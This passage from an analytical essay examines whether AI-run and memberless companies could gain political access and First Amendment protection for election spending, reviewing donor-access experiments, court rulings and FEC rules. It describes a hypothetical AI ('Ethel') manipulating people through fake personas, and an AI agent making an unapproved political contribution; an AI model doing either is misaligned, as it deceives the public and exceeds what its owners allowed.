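| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% | 0.26 |
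| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% | – |

Offices that expected donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for offices that expected constituents. If legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff are included, the shares are 18.8 and 5.5 percent.

These percentages represent few meetings: the 12.5 percent is eight offices out of 64, and the 2.4 percent is three out of 127. If the donor offices had offered somebody at the top level at the same rate as the others, one or two would have done so instead of eight.

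The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. To calculate this, Kalla and Broockman assumed that each office would have offered the same meeting whichever email it received. They then repeatedly simulated the random assignment within the groups of three and counted how often a gap that large appeared. For a meeting with the chief of staff or the member of Congress, it appeared in about 0.6 percent of the simulations. The results for the top two ranks and the top three ranks both remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running five tests.

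The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain (p = 0.07), and a single test across the whole scale gave p = 0.05, the usual borderline for significance. The word "donors" very probably did bring more senior people to the meetings, but an exact repeat of the experiment could easily find a much smaller effect.

Donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting of any kind. About 48 percent of the donor offices and 43 percent of the constituent offices agreed to one, a difference that chance could explain. (In one sentence of the article, the authors give the shares that refused a meeting as the shares that granted one. Their table is right, and it fits the total of 86 meetings reported by Time.)

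None of these offices knew the attendees, yet the word "donor" helped them reach senior people whom an ordinary lobbyist might need years of acquaintance to reach. This supports the idea that money brings access but weakens the idea that access depends on an existing relationship. However, the offices had agreed to talk with about a dozen human beings from their own district. Kalla and Broockman also measured meetings, not policy, and the few legislators who went on to cosponsor the bill came in equal shares from both groups.

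The result probably also describes how legislators treat donors on their own side. All the offices belonged to one party, and CREDO wrote that its members wanted to tell the legislator why "his base" supported the bill. A company that had just spent millions attacking a legislator would have a very different reputation in the meeting.

### Why an office might prefer donors

The obvious explanation is that the offices hoped for money. Somebody who has given to one campaign may give to another, so a donor is worth meeting even if she has never supported this legislator. An office may also want to keep her from funding the legislator's opponent. *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, the researchers' summary for the journal's website, adds that offices may have taken the mention of donations as an implicit threat.

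Other explanations have nothing to do with raising money. Offices may have expected donors to know more about policy, to care more about the bill, or to be a better guide to what other party activists think. They may also have inferred from the mention of donations that CREDO considered the issue especially important.

Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations. They argue that this matters little for political equality, because people who can't afford to donate lose out in every case. But it matters a lot for an AI-run firm. If offices hope for checks, a firm that is barred from giving treasury money to candidates has little to offer them. If they worry about money going to an opponent, a firm with $10 million for advertising should get a very quick reply. If they want to know what party activists think, a firm with no members has nothing to tell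 them, however much it spends.

CREDO always told the offices that the attendees were local, so Kalla and Broockman's experiment also does not show how offices would treat donors who are not constituents, such as people from other states or a company with no human owner.

### Later studies with weaker or null results

In May 2019 a team of political scientists ran a related experiment on local governments. They emailed one council member in each of 1,392 municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and asked for a copy of every email they had received in the past week. The senders were invented, and each was randomly assigned to describe himself as a frequent voter or a frequent political donor. Some of the emails were informal, and others cited the state's public-records law and mentioned that the sender had copied in a lawyer.

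Calling oneself a donor did not help. Self-described donors were 1.2 percentage points less likely than voters to get a reply within 30 days and 1.3 points less likely to get the emails, and they waited about half a day longer for an answer. Chance could easily explain all three differences. The sample was large enough to make it unlikely that donors had an advantage of more than about four points in the reply rate. Citing the law raised the reply rate by 9 points and the share of requests that the municipality fulfilled by 5.

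Differences between a records request and a meeting could explain this. Most municipalities must legally answer records requests, so officials have less freedom to favor donors. A donor who asks to read a council member's emails may also look more like an opponent than a supporter. City politicians may depend less on donations than members of Congress do, and the sender did not claim to have given to anyone on the council.

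The two experiments may also conflict less than they seem to. In Congress, too, donors were not clearly more likely to have their requests granted, but they got access to more senior people. The researchers who wrote to the municipalities did not compare the seniority of the officials who dealt with donors and voters.

The same reading fits an experiment that Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2023) ran on 436 congressional staffers in *More than Mere Access*. They described an imaginary meeting request to each staffer, varying who made it, what it was for and what evidence came with it. Staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. But they were asked whether they would take the meeting, not which colleague they would send. It was also a survey, so staffers could claim to treat everybody equally without having to turn any donors away, as they would with real requests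 in a busy week.

An earlier experiment, published by Chin, Bond and Geva in 2000, also found no preferential access for PACs. Nobody appears to have repeated the CREDO experiment on Congress itself, so the claim that donors reach more senior people depends largely on one experiment with 191 offices in one summer.

Liu studied the question using reports on lobbying for foreign clients. A 1938 law requires Americans who lobby for foreign governments, companies and other organizations to report their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions to the Department of Justice. Liu used machine learning to find requests for access to members of Congress in thousands of these reports filed between 1998 and 2019, and to classify each request as successful or not.

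The lobbyists sought access almost exclusively to legislators they had given money to. Those who had contributed succeeded more often than those who had not, especially in reaching the legislators themselves instead of their staff. But this held only when the lobbyist and the legislator shared a party and had similar views. Liu says the data cannot show whether the contributions caused the access, since a lobbyist could easily give to old friends who would have taken the call anyway. The pattern fits Hall and Wayman's view that money mostly keeps friends active, but it would also appear if money did nothing and friends simply talked to each other.

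### Whether independent spending earns meetings

An AI-run firm would do most of its election spending independently, and no study has tested whether this earns access as contributions seem to. In *Citizens United*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "there is only scant evidence that independent expenditures even ingratiate". Kalla and Broockman quote this line in *Evidence that Legislators Grant Special Access to Donors*, a 2016 policy brief, as an example of the view that their results call into question. But the CREDO members were mainly small donors, and none cited large gifts to super PACs. The researchers infer that big donors must get a hearing even more easily. That is plausible, but it concerns richer people who give money and may not apply to a company that buys its own advertisements.

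Independent spending might win more access to a legislator than a contribution, because the sums are far larger and a spender she ignores may spend against her at the next election. But it might also win less, because she can't use the money to pay her staff or cover a shortfall. A researcher could compare the two by repeating the CREDO experiment with "donors" replaced by a description of people who had paid for independent advertising. Nobody seems to have tried this, perhaps partly because some offices would probably treat such an email as a threat.

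Secrecy would make things harder for the firm. All the CREDO members had donated, but their donations could do little for those introduced as constituents, because the offices did not know about the money. A company that hides its money behind a nonprofit has the same problem. It could tell the legislator privately what it had paid for, but it would need a person to do this, and that person would have to be careful not to turn the conversation into coordination or a bribe.

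### Who would attend the meeting

Software could probably handle the request for a meeting, since neither experiment required the sender to know anyone in the office. An employee emailed CREDO's requests without naming the people who would attend. In the public-records experiment, about four in ten municipalities replied to fictitious people.

The meeting itself is more uncertain, because no study has tested whether a congressional office would knowingly meet an AI agent. CREDO offered to talk by phone, and an agent can now do that too, as Luna did when it interviewed applicants for the shop in San Francisco. An office might agree because the call would take only half an hour of a junior aide's time. It might also refuse, because software cannot vote and a newspaper could make the meeting look ridiculous. The firm could hide that the caller was software, but an office that found out later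 would have good reason never to take its calls again.

A simpler solution is to hire a person. *Citizen and lobbyist access to Members of Congress* (Brodbeck, Harrigan and Smith, 2013) describes an experiment in which one author called all 100 Senate offices in 2010 and asked to discuss a health care bill that had stalled in committee, first as a private citizen and then as a registered lobbyist. The caller got 7 meetings as a citizen and 27 as a lobbyist. Campaign contributions and party affiliation had little effect, and only 8 offices asked whether the lobbyist had any interest in the senator's state.

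One person made all the calls, about a single bill, and always called as a citizen first, so the second round may have benefited from better timing or from the earlier call. Still, the gap is large and suggests that a hired professional can get into many offices without being a constituent. The lobbyists in Liu's data do this work for organizations abroad that a senator may never meet, and they supply both the contributions and the personal connection. An AI-run firm that hired an American lobbyist would use much the same arrangement, though nobody has studied how offices react when the client is software.

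A lobbyist who gets a meeting with a legislator may still fail to persuade them. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who had once been an intern at the legislature briefed lawmakers in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills afterwards. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, support among them rose by about 4 percentage points. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed lawmakers asking them to post in support of education funding, again with no measurable effect.

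All three lobbyists had strong relationships in their legislatures, so knowing people was not enough either. The researchers suggest that legislators trusted the staffer more because he was nonpartisan. But these efforts were modest. The lobbyists offered policy information but no money, and three of the experiments relied on emails that some legislators may never have read.

Camp and colleagues also describe two related experiments. Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists could change legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by lobbying the staff in the capitol building. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee made no difference to state legislators, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. A memberless firm could pay a lobbyist to take an aide to dinner, but it would have more trouble finding constituents who cared about its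 problems, unless it had employees or customers in the district who wanted what it wanted.

The firm might also do better by paying someone else to make its case. Furnas and colleagues found that staffers were more likely to use information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. A company run by software could fund such a think tank, as a company run by people can. The think tank would employ people staffers already trusted, and those people might have their own views about what to recommend.

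An AI-managed firm has an easier way to get people into meetings with legislators, because some of its human owners are probably constituents of a legislator who matters to the firm. Ridgeline's shareholders could leave every business decision to an agent and still go to see their senator. A memberless firm would have to hire everyone who spoke for it, and if its lobbyist left for another client, it might have nobody else who had ever met the senator.

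## The view that the right to spend belongs to the people behind a company

People who take the third view think that a company may spend freely on elections only because human beings have joined together in it and speak through it. If they are right, a company with no human beings in it has no claim to the freedom that companies won in *Citizens United*. It could hire a lobbyist to make up for having no people of its own, but it could not hire anyone to hold constitutional rights for it. A legislature could then forbid it to spend anything on elections.

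This argument depends on why the First Amendment covers companies, not on how politicians respond to money or how capable AI becomes. The Supreme Court has given two reasons: companies are associations of citizens, and voters benefit from hearing from them. Both reasons apply to an ordinary company, so judges have had little need to choose between them.

### Citizens speaking through a company

If three truckers may each buy a radio spot for Dana Ruiz, they may presumably pool their money and buy a longer one. It would be strange if they lost that right by registering the pool as a company to open a bank account. The majority in *Citizens United* reasoned similarly, writing that Congress may not punish "citizens, or associations of citizens, for simply engaging in political speech". Campaign Legal Center's *Citizens United v. FEC* quotes this passage in its summary of the ruling.

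In a concurrence excerpted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout I*, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that groups were already speaking on politics when the First Amendment was new. An antislavery Quaker corporation, for example, petitioned the First Congress and handed out pamphlets in 1790. Scalia accepted that the Bill of Rights sets out the rights of men and women, not of trees or polar bears, but he argued that a person's right to speak includes the right to speak together with other people.

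The idea is much older than 2010. Murgui Orsucci's *Corporations' First Amendment Rights and Algorithmic Cocoons* (2026) traces it through the Supreme Court's early cases. In 1809 the justices let a federally chartered bank sue in federal court on the basis of its members' citizenship. In 1906 they called a corporation "but an association of individuals with a distinct name", and held that it had some protection against unreasonable searches of its papers but no right against self-incrimination.

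On this association rationale, banning Ridgeline Freight's advertisements would be wrong because it would stop the company's shareholders from using money they had pooled. Banning a memberless firm's advertisements would not stop anyone, since the founder, who has withdrawn from the company, can still buy advertisements with whatever money she kept. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Barrett's Netchoice Concurrence Raises Questions Relevant to TikTok Case* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 statement of the premise, that corporations are "composed of human beings with First Amendment rights" and so have such rights themselves. If that is why corporations have these rights, the reason does not apply to a company with no people in it.

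But many human-run companies fit the description badly too. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting in *Citizens United* for four justices, called corporate speech "derivative speech, speech by proxy". He asked who is really speaking when a business attacks a candidate. Customers and employees usually have no say. Shareholders have little part in the decision, and managers may not know the shareholders' politics. The officers make the decision, but they are not supposed to use company money to express their own views. Ridgeline's shareholders probably bought their stock for the dividends, and some may like Paul Hale.

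Stevens meant this as an argument for limiting all corporate election spending. Someone who wants to keep *Citizens United*'s protection for human-run firms but deny it to memberless ones needs to answer him. The best available answer is that shareholders have some control, even if they rarely use it, because they can replace the directors or sell their stock.

### Speech for the sake of the audience

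In 1976 Massachusetts voters were about to decide whether the state could tax personal incomes at graduated rates. Two national banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to spend money opposing the proposal, but state law made that a crime. A company could spend on a ballot question only if the question materially affected its business, and the legislature had declared that a question solely about taxing individuals never did. Companies that broke the law faced fines of up to $50,000, and their officers up to a year in prison.

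Massachusetts's highest court asked how far a company's free speech rights match a person's, and decided that a company has such rights only when its business or property is at stake. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the state court had "posed the wrong question". He said judges should ask whether a law restricts the kind of expression that the First Amendment exists to protect, which plainly includes debate about taxes. He wrote that the worth of such speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source".

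Under this listener rationale, Powell did not need to say who was speaking through the banks, because voters were entitled to hear the argument whoever made it. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that ideas that are not the product of "individual choice" deserve less protection. Powell answered in a footnote that White's test would also weaken protection for newspaper editorials and anything else a corporate body publishes. His reply is less convincing for a firm with no members, because a newspaper editorial has human authors.

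Powell limited the ruling's scope. He declined to say whether companies have every free speech right that individuals have, or whether a reason too weak to justify restricting individuals might justify restricting companies. He also noted that Massachusetts had not shown that corporate money had overwhelmed other voices in its referendums. In another footnote, which the FEC reproduces, he wrote that the ruling "implies no comparable right" in campaigns for public office.

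The majority in *Citizens United* removed the last of these limits. It read *Bellotti* as resting on a general principle that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, and it applied that principle to candidate elections. It rejected the argument that companies deserve less protection because they are not "natural persons". Voters, it said, must be free to get information from diverse sources. (Stevens had voted with Powell in 1978. He evidently did not think that he had signed up for this.)

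The majority did accept that the government may restrict speech because of who the speaker is in a few settings: public schools, prisons, the armed forces and the civil service. It justified these exceptions by the government's need to carry out its own functions. An advertisement from a memberless firm would not interfere with running a prison or an army, so none of these exceptions would cover it.

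The majority's treatment of corporate PACs is also a problem for the third view. If the right belonged only to the people behind a company, they could use it by giving to the company's PAC, and a ban on treasury spending would restrict them little. The government made roughly this argument. The majority replied that a PAC is a separate association from the company, so the PAC's freedom to speak does not let the company speak. That seems to matter only if the company's speech has some value of its own.

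Yet the listener rationale may still require a speaker. The political scientist Martin Shapiro, summarizing *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, describes the Court as protecting a "willing speaker" for the sake of the public. In 1978 nobody doubted that a bank's directors were willing, and the justices had no reason to consider whether software can be willing in the relevant sense.

### The two reasons applied to three kinds of company

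If voters hear the same radio spot against Paul Hale from Ridgeline under its human managers, from Ridgeline under an AI agent, and from a memberless firm, they learn the same things about his bill each time. On the listener rationale, all three spots deserve protection. A voter might reasonably give less weight to the memberless firm's spot, since she cannot learn from it what any living person wants. That is a good reason to make the firm disclose what it is, but a weaker reason to stop her from hearing the spot.

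Whether the association rationale covers an AI-run company's campaign spending depends on what the rationale requires of the people in the company. It might be enough for them to own the company, or they might also need the power to change its course. The strictest version would require a human being to choose the message. The table also includes one of Bayern's fallback constructions, a company with 1,000 paid strangers as members and a standing bloc that votes down every change.

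| Company | Informs voters | Has human members | Members can change its course | A human chose the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeline, human-run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ridgeline, AI-managed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone approves it |
| 1,000 paid strangers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Memberless firm | Yes | No | No | Only the founder, long ago |

Membership alone is too easy a test. If it were enough, a founder could buy a constitutional right for the company by paying strangers a nominal sum to join. Those strangers would not have joined in order to speak, and they could not block any message the software produced. But requiring that people joined in order to speak would also exclude most of Ridgeline's shareholders.

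Control seems the most workable place to draw the line. Powell lent this some support in *Bellotti* when he wrote that shareholders could decide through "the procedures of corporate democracy" whether their company should join a public debate. On this test, an AI-managed Ridgeline keeps its right because its shareholders can dismiss the agent. The 1,000 strangers' company has no such right because they cannot change anything. Bayern's pair of companies that own each other also fails, because tracing their ownership never leads to a human.

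Requiring a human to choose the message would be stricter, but it would make little practical difference to AI-managed firms. Ridgeline's board could spend ten minutes approving the agent's advertising plan. A judge would have to decide whether a director who approves 400 advertisements without reading them has chosen anything. Ruling against Ridgeline on this point would be awkward, because busy human executives approve their consultants' work in much the same way.

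A memberless firm could argue that its founder chose the message when she wrote its instructions, much as a dead person's will can direct money to a cause. This argument is most persuasive if the instructions contain the advertisement's actual words, and much less so if she told the software to protect the cloud-storage business and, nine years later, it attacks a senator she had never heard of over a bill that did not exist when she left.

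### Siebecker's case against corporate speech rights

In *The Incompatibility of Artificial Intelligence and Citizens United* (2022), Michael Siebecker argues that the spread of AI through ordinary companies is reason enough to cut back the political rights of companies in general, not only memberless ones. He summarizes the argument in *Chat GPT and Corporate Political Speech*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

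Siebecker starts from the premise that *Citizens United* gave companies essentially the same political speech rights as human beings by treating them as constitutional persons. He is roughly right about the result, at least for independent spending, but wrong about the reasoning. Powell had set aside the question of whether companies have the same rights as people, and the majority in 2010 built on his opinion. Proving that an AI-run company is nothing like a person would rebut the association rationale but not the listener rationale. For that, Siebecker needs a reason why voters should not hear the speech, and he uses most of his other premises to try to supply one.

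He next argues that companies take part in politics mainly for profit, and that AI lets them manipulate people to get it. In his invented example, a gun manufacturer called Fun Guns has falling sales and hires consultants who use an AI called Ethel. Ethel finds that people buy more guns when they are racist, nationalist, distrustful of the media and afraid of the government, so it sets out to instill these attitudes. It builds a profile of each consumer and creates fake social media users who befriend the targets and try to change their views without ever mentioning Fun Guns.

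The example is disturbing, and Siebecker thinks it is close to what companies already do. But people run Fun Guns, and human consultants brought in Ethel. The scheme is objectionable because it deceives people, and the deception would be just as bad if Fun Guns had hired 500 people to pose as other people. A law against fake personas or secret sponsorship would address that deception more directly than a law about who runs the company. Murgui Orsucci makes a related distinction for online platforms, between editorial expression and the systems that adjust what each user sees according to past behavior. If courts accepted that distinction, a legislature might be able to regulate Ethel's targeting without deciding whether Fun Guns has a right to speak.

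Siebecker's premise about control does concern AI-run firms. He says that AI is taking over decisions that managers used to make, and that AI entities can already own and operate businesses without effective human oversight. This description is premature, since memberless firms are still theoretical and humans still oversee the shops that AI agents manage, but it is more plausible as a prediction about companies' internal decisions.

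Siebecker concludes that equal speech rights for companies would surrender politics to "algorithmic entities" and are incompatible with human sovereignty. But people still cast the votes and can ignore advertisements, so if spending wins few elections, they have lost little sovereignty. Siebecker could reply that *Bellotti* left room for evidence that corporate voices had become overwhelming, and that AI may one day provide it. That would be an empirical claim that needs proof, rather than a claim about what companies are.

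Even if every premise held, Siebecker's remedy would be broader than the problem. The threat to human sovereignty comes from companies that humans do not control, but he would also cut back the rights of companies that humans do control. In *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation* (2024), he asked whether directors' legal duties should require them to align a company's conduct with the preferences of its shareholders and other stakeholders. Such a duty might help with Fun Guns, but a memberless firm has no shareholders or directors.

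### Sunstein on listeners and machines

Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that AI has no free speech rights of its own. He puts it in the same category as toasters, blankets and radios, though he allows that a future AI with more human characteristics might make the question harder. He still thinks there are limits on how the government may regulate AI speech. For example, he considers a law forbidding any AI to criticize the president unconstitutional, and he looks for the person whose rights it would violate.

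Sunstein argues that a First Amendment violation has to violate somebody's rights, so he rejects the view that the amendment forbids viewpoint discrimination whoever or whatever the target is. He also considers protecting the people who make or use the AI. That works when a novelist uses a chatbot to draft a chapter, but the argument weakens as the AI becomes more independent. If the government silences Frankenstein's monster, he says, it probably has not violated Dr. Frankenstein's rights. This reasoning weakens a founder's claim that limits on a memberless firm's spending violate the founder's own rights.

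So he relies on the rights of people who want to hear what the AI produces. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The Court recognized that the professors had a right to hear Mandel even though he had no First Amendment right to enter the country, so listeners can have rights when the speaker has none.

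But the professors lost. The Court held that the government needed only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason to keep Mandel out. Sunstein attributes the ruling to the government's special power over its borders. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors strong protection for AI speech, gives the case less weight. In *AI + 1A* (2026), he calls it "a wash" and leaves it out of his list of precedents.

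Supreme Court decisions protecting the right to receive speech could support a right to hear AI. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court held that this requirement restricted the First Amendment rights of the addressee, Corliss Lamont, who wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*. In 1943 the Court protected a Jehovah's Witness who took leaflets from door to door, although some households had complained. Those households had not asked for the leaflets, so it would be difficult to limit a right to hear AI to people who ask a chatbot questions and exclude people who hear a radio advertisement.

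Sunstein's categories suggest how a judge might approach a ban on election spending by AI-run companies, though he does not discuss such companies. A law that let memberless firms praise incumbents but not attack them would discriminate by viewpoint, and courts would almost certainly strike it down. A law barring these firms from all election advertising would be neutral between candidates but would still single out a subject, and courts usually strike down such laws too. Sunstein thinks courts often uphold restrictions that ignore content, and one of his examples is a flat ban on certain kinds of AI. A legislature might therefore find it easier to abolish memberless firms than to keep them out of elections.

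Sunstein's article ends by saying that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped without violating the First Amendment. This line follows a discussion of speech that nobody has a right to make, such as libel and false advertising. Reading it to mean that any firm without members can be silenced would contradict the rest of the article. Sunstein also concedes that the central question, whether people have a First Amendment right to hear AI, remains unanswered.

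### Barrett's question and the early rulings

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. According to the Court's syllabus, it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the challenges. The majority nevertheless indicated that a platform exercises editorial judgment, much as a newspaper does, when it selects posts by its own standards.

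Barrett joined that majority but wrote separately about AI. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful and take them down. She does not answer in the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, saying only that technology may weaken the connection between what the platform does and anyone's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar doubt in an opinion that two other justices joined. Civitas Institute quotes him asking whether an AI's decisions are "equally expressive as the decisions made by humans."

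Barrett's example of a tool told to remove whatever is hateful is close to an AI-managed firm. Ridgeline's shareholders might give their agent an instruction that is about as specific, telling it to protect the company in the November election and leaving it to decide which candidates are a threat. Barrett's two remarks then support different conclusions. Ridgeline is composed of human beings with First Amendment rights, so it should have such rights itself, but no human being chose to attack Paul Hale.

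Barrett's question is limited evidence of how courts would treat an AI's campaign advertisement. She raised it in a concurrence, which does not bind lower courts, and she was writing about the removal of other people's posts, where a judge has to work out whether the removal expresses anything. An advertisement that urges people to vote against Hale is obviously a message. Still, AEI's *Going Granular with the Tech Savvy Justice Barrett* reads her as hinting that an AI's decisions might be too distant from human ones to deserve protection. According to JOLT Digest, courts have also cited the *Moody* majority's similar reservation, about algorithms that merely follow users' behavior, in letting cases against Meta and TikTok go forward. Both cases concerned feeds, not text that an AI had written.

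A federal court in Florida considered AI-written text in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company behind it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling is weak authority because the judge only declined to end the case early and did not decide that the output lacks protection.

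Barthold thinks the judge got it badly wrong, and he says that requiring a human choice behind each output is unworkable. Besides the right to receive information, he relies on the editorial choices of AI developers, who select the training data, set the model's objectives and design its guardrails. That defense is plausible for a company like Character Technologies, but it does little for a memberless firm that rents its model from a developer, because the editorial choices are then the developer's, and the developer may have no opinion about Paul Hale. In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) also bases protection for AI output on the people and companies around it, namely developers, deployers, users and listeners. When a memberless firm runs an advertisement, the listeners are again the only people on that list with an obvious stake in hearing it.

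Ehrett (2026) made the opposing case a month after Barthold's, in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, published by the Institute for Family Studies. He warns that corporate speech law is, in practice, the most straightforward route to legal personhood for AI. He quotes the brief's argument in the Florida case that the First Amendment protects "speech by non-human corporations" and so does not depend on a human speaker. On one reading of this argument, a chatbot's words are the speech of the company that controls it, and the chatbot shares the company's protection.

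In a memberless firm, the software would rely on the company for its rights, and the company, with only the software to speak for it, would have to get its rights from the software. Someone who holds the association view can fairly say that neither has any rights to give the other. Ehrett would tie freedom of speech to human nature, as he says Americans of the founding era did. That would certainly exclude software, but it would be hard to exclude only software, since by his own account the same tradition left little room for the rights of business corporations.

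Ehrett also describes an Ohio bill declaring that no AI system shall have any form of legal personhood. That alone would not settle the matter, because in Bayern's construction the legal person is the LLC, which owns the software as equipment.

### Foreign citizens and election spending

Federal law already bars one large group of speakers from election spending because of who they are. Foreign citizens who are not permanent residents may not contribute to candidates or pay for independent expenditures. Two foreign citizens living and working in the United States on temporary visas challenged the ban. They wanted to give money to candidates, parties and outside groups, and to pay for their own election messages. A three-judge court ruled against them in 2011.

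Kavanaugh (2011), then an appeals court judge, wrote in the opinion for *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* that the government may keep foreign citizens out of activities that belong to "democratic self-government". States may refuse to let them vote, sit on juries, work as police officers or teach in public schools, and he placed spending on elections in the same category. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without writing an opinion.

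This is the most useful precedent for the third view. The plaintiffs were people who lived in the country and had opinions about its government. Many American voters might have wanted to hear from them, but the court upheld the ban. If listeners' interests always decided the matter, the plaintiffs should have won. And if a legislature can bar a foreign lawyer in New York from spending money on an election, it seems odd that it could not bar a program with no home, no neighbors and no stake in the result.

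It is hard to say what puts the memberless firm outside the community that governs itself. Its inability to vote or serve on a jury can't be the reason, because General Motors can't do those things either. The plaintiffs in *Bluman* made this point about companies and children, and Kavanaugh answered that minors and American corporations belong to the American political community, while foreign citizens by definition do not. A memberless firm registered in Delaware is, on paper, an American company, so to exclude it a judge would have to say that companies belong to the community through the people in them. That is the association rationale again, so *Bluman* mainly helps those who already accept it.

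The two exclusions may also have different purposes. People have long feared foreign interference in elections, and a foreign citizen may owe loyalty to another government. A memberless firm with an American founder owes loyalty to nobody. Its defenders could call that harmless, though voters may find a spender with no loyalties at least as worrying as one with foreign loyalties. In *Moody*, Barrett asked about platforms that take orders from executives abroad and platforms that leave decisions to AI. As The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes, she listed both as cases in which the usual protection might not fully apply.

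*Bluman* is also open to challenge. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Jones Day (2011) argued that talking about an election is different from taking part in government, so the cases on juries and police officers should not control. This objection is serious because a juror exercises power over other people, while an advertiser only tries to persuade them. *Contextualizing Corruption*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, supports a ban on foreign-funded expenditures but says *Bluman* rests on "shaky foundations".

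A ban on campaign spending modeled on *Bluman* and limited to firms that no human owns or controls would have a reasonable chance in court. It would not affect ordinary companies' rights, so a justice could uphold it without overruling *Citizens United*. A ban on spending by AI-managed firms with human owners would be much harder to defend, because the owners could correctly say that it restricted what they did with their own company.

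The narrower ban might achieve little. Kavanaugh read the foreign spending law to cover independent messages only when they openly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* objects that foreigners can therefore spend millions on advertisements that avoid a few phrases. Under a law with the same limit, a memberless firm could not tell voters to defeat Paul Hale, but it could spend its $10 million telling them that his bill would empty the supermarket shelves.

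## Where campaign finance law requires a human being

Congress has passed no such ban, so a memberless firm trying to influence an election would currently work under the same rules as Ridgeline Freight. The people who wrote those rules assumed that humans run companies. Some of the rules require only a human name and signature, which a firm could get by hiring one person. Others require people to contribute their own money, and no firm may lawfully fund those contributions.

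### The ban on treasury contributions

Federal law forbids "any corporation whatever" to make a contribution or an expenditure in connection with a federal election. *Citizens United* ended the ban on independent expenditures, but Congress never removed the words from the U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*. For most companies, the FEC's own version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, bans only contributions. In a note under the rule, the FEC accepts that companies may give to super PACs, the committees that make only independent expenditures, because two courts have held so. It adds that it "has not conducted a rulemaking in response to these cases", so companies that give to super PACs are relying on the court decisions and the FEC's note.

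The ban applies whoever runs the corporation, so one run by software is barred from writing Dana Ruiz a check, just as Ridgeline is. The law also forbids any officer or director to "consent" to a banned gift, and any candidate or committee to knowingly accept one. If Ridgeline's AI agent sends Ruiz $3,000 overnight, the company has broken the law, but perhaps no officer consented. Ruiz's campaign would also break the law if it knowingly kept the money.

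Companies with federal contracts also may not contribute "to any person for any political purpose or use", but they may still run a PAC. A memberless contractor therefore could not give to super PACs, as other memberless companies could, and its own PAC would be of little use without human donors.

### When the company is an LLC

Bayern builds his memberless firm from an LLC, and an LLC does not always count as a corporation under these rules. The FEC's attribution rule sorts LLCs by how they pay federal income tax. An LLC that has chosen to pay tax as a corporation, or has publicly traded shares, falls under the corporate ban. An LLC that pays tax as a partnership may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the gift also counts against its members' own limits, usually in proportion to their shares of the profits. If an LLC has one human member and has not chosen corporate taxation,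 the whole gift counts as that person's. The LLC must tell the recipient how to divide the gift and confirm that it may lawfully give.

A memberless firm has nobody to divide the gift among. If it chose to be taxed as a corporation, the ban would apply to it. Otherwise, it could not name anyone as the source of its gift to Ruiz, and a careful campaign would return the money. Bayern's pair of LLCs that own each other would have the same problem, since each could name only the other.

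His company with 1,000 paid strangers is in a stronger position because it has human members. If they shared profits equally, a $3,500 gift would count as $3.50 from each of them. The attribution rule doesn't prevent software from choosing the candidate. But recruiting 1,000 people and checking that none of them is a foreign citizen is a lot of work for a $3,500 gift.

In 2022 the commissioners gave notice that the attribution rule also covers contributions to super PACs. Those contributions have no size limit, so the rule's purpose here is disclosure. The super PAC should report the people behind the LLC as well as the LLC's name. No authority appears to have ruled on what the super PAC should report when an LLC has no people behind it.

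### Whom a corporate PAC may ask

A corporate PAC can give money to candidates under the company's name, but the money has to come from people. The company may ask for contributions only from its stockholders, its executive or administrative personnel, and the families of both. Twice a year it may also write to its other employees at home, but it must design the mailing so that it cannot tell who gave $50 or less.

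The statute defines executive or administrative personnel as "individuals employed by a corporation" who draw a salary and have managerial, professional or similar responsibilities. An AI agent is not an individual and draws no salary. The FEC's regulation also excludes consultants who are not employees, so a firm could not ask a lobbyist on retainer for a contribution.

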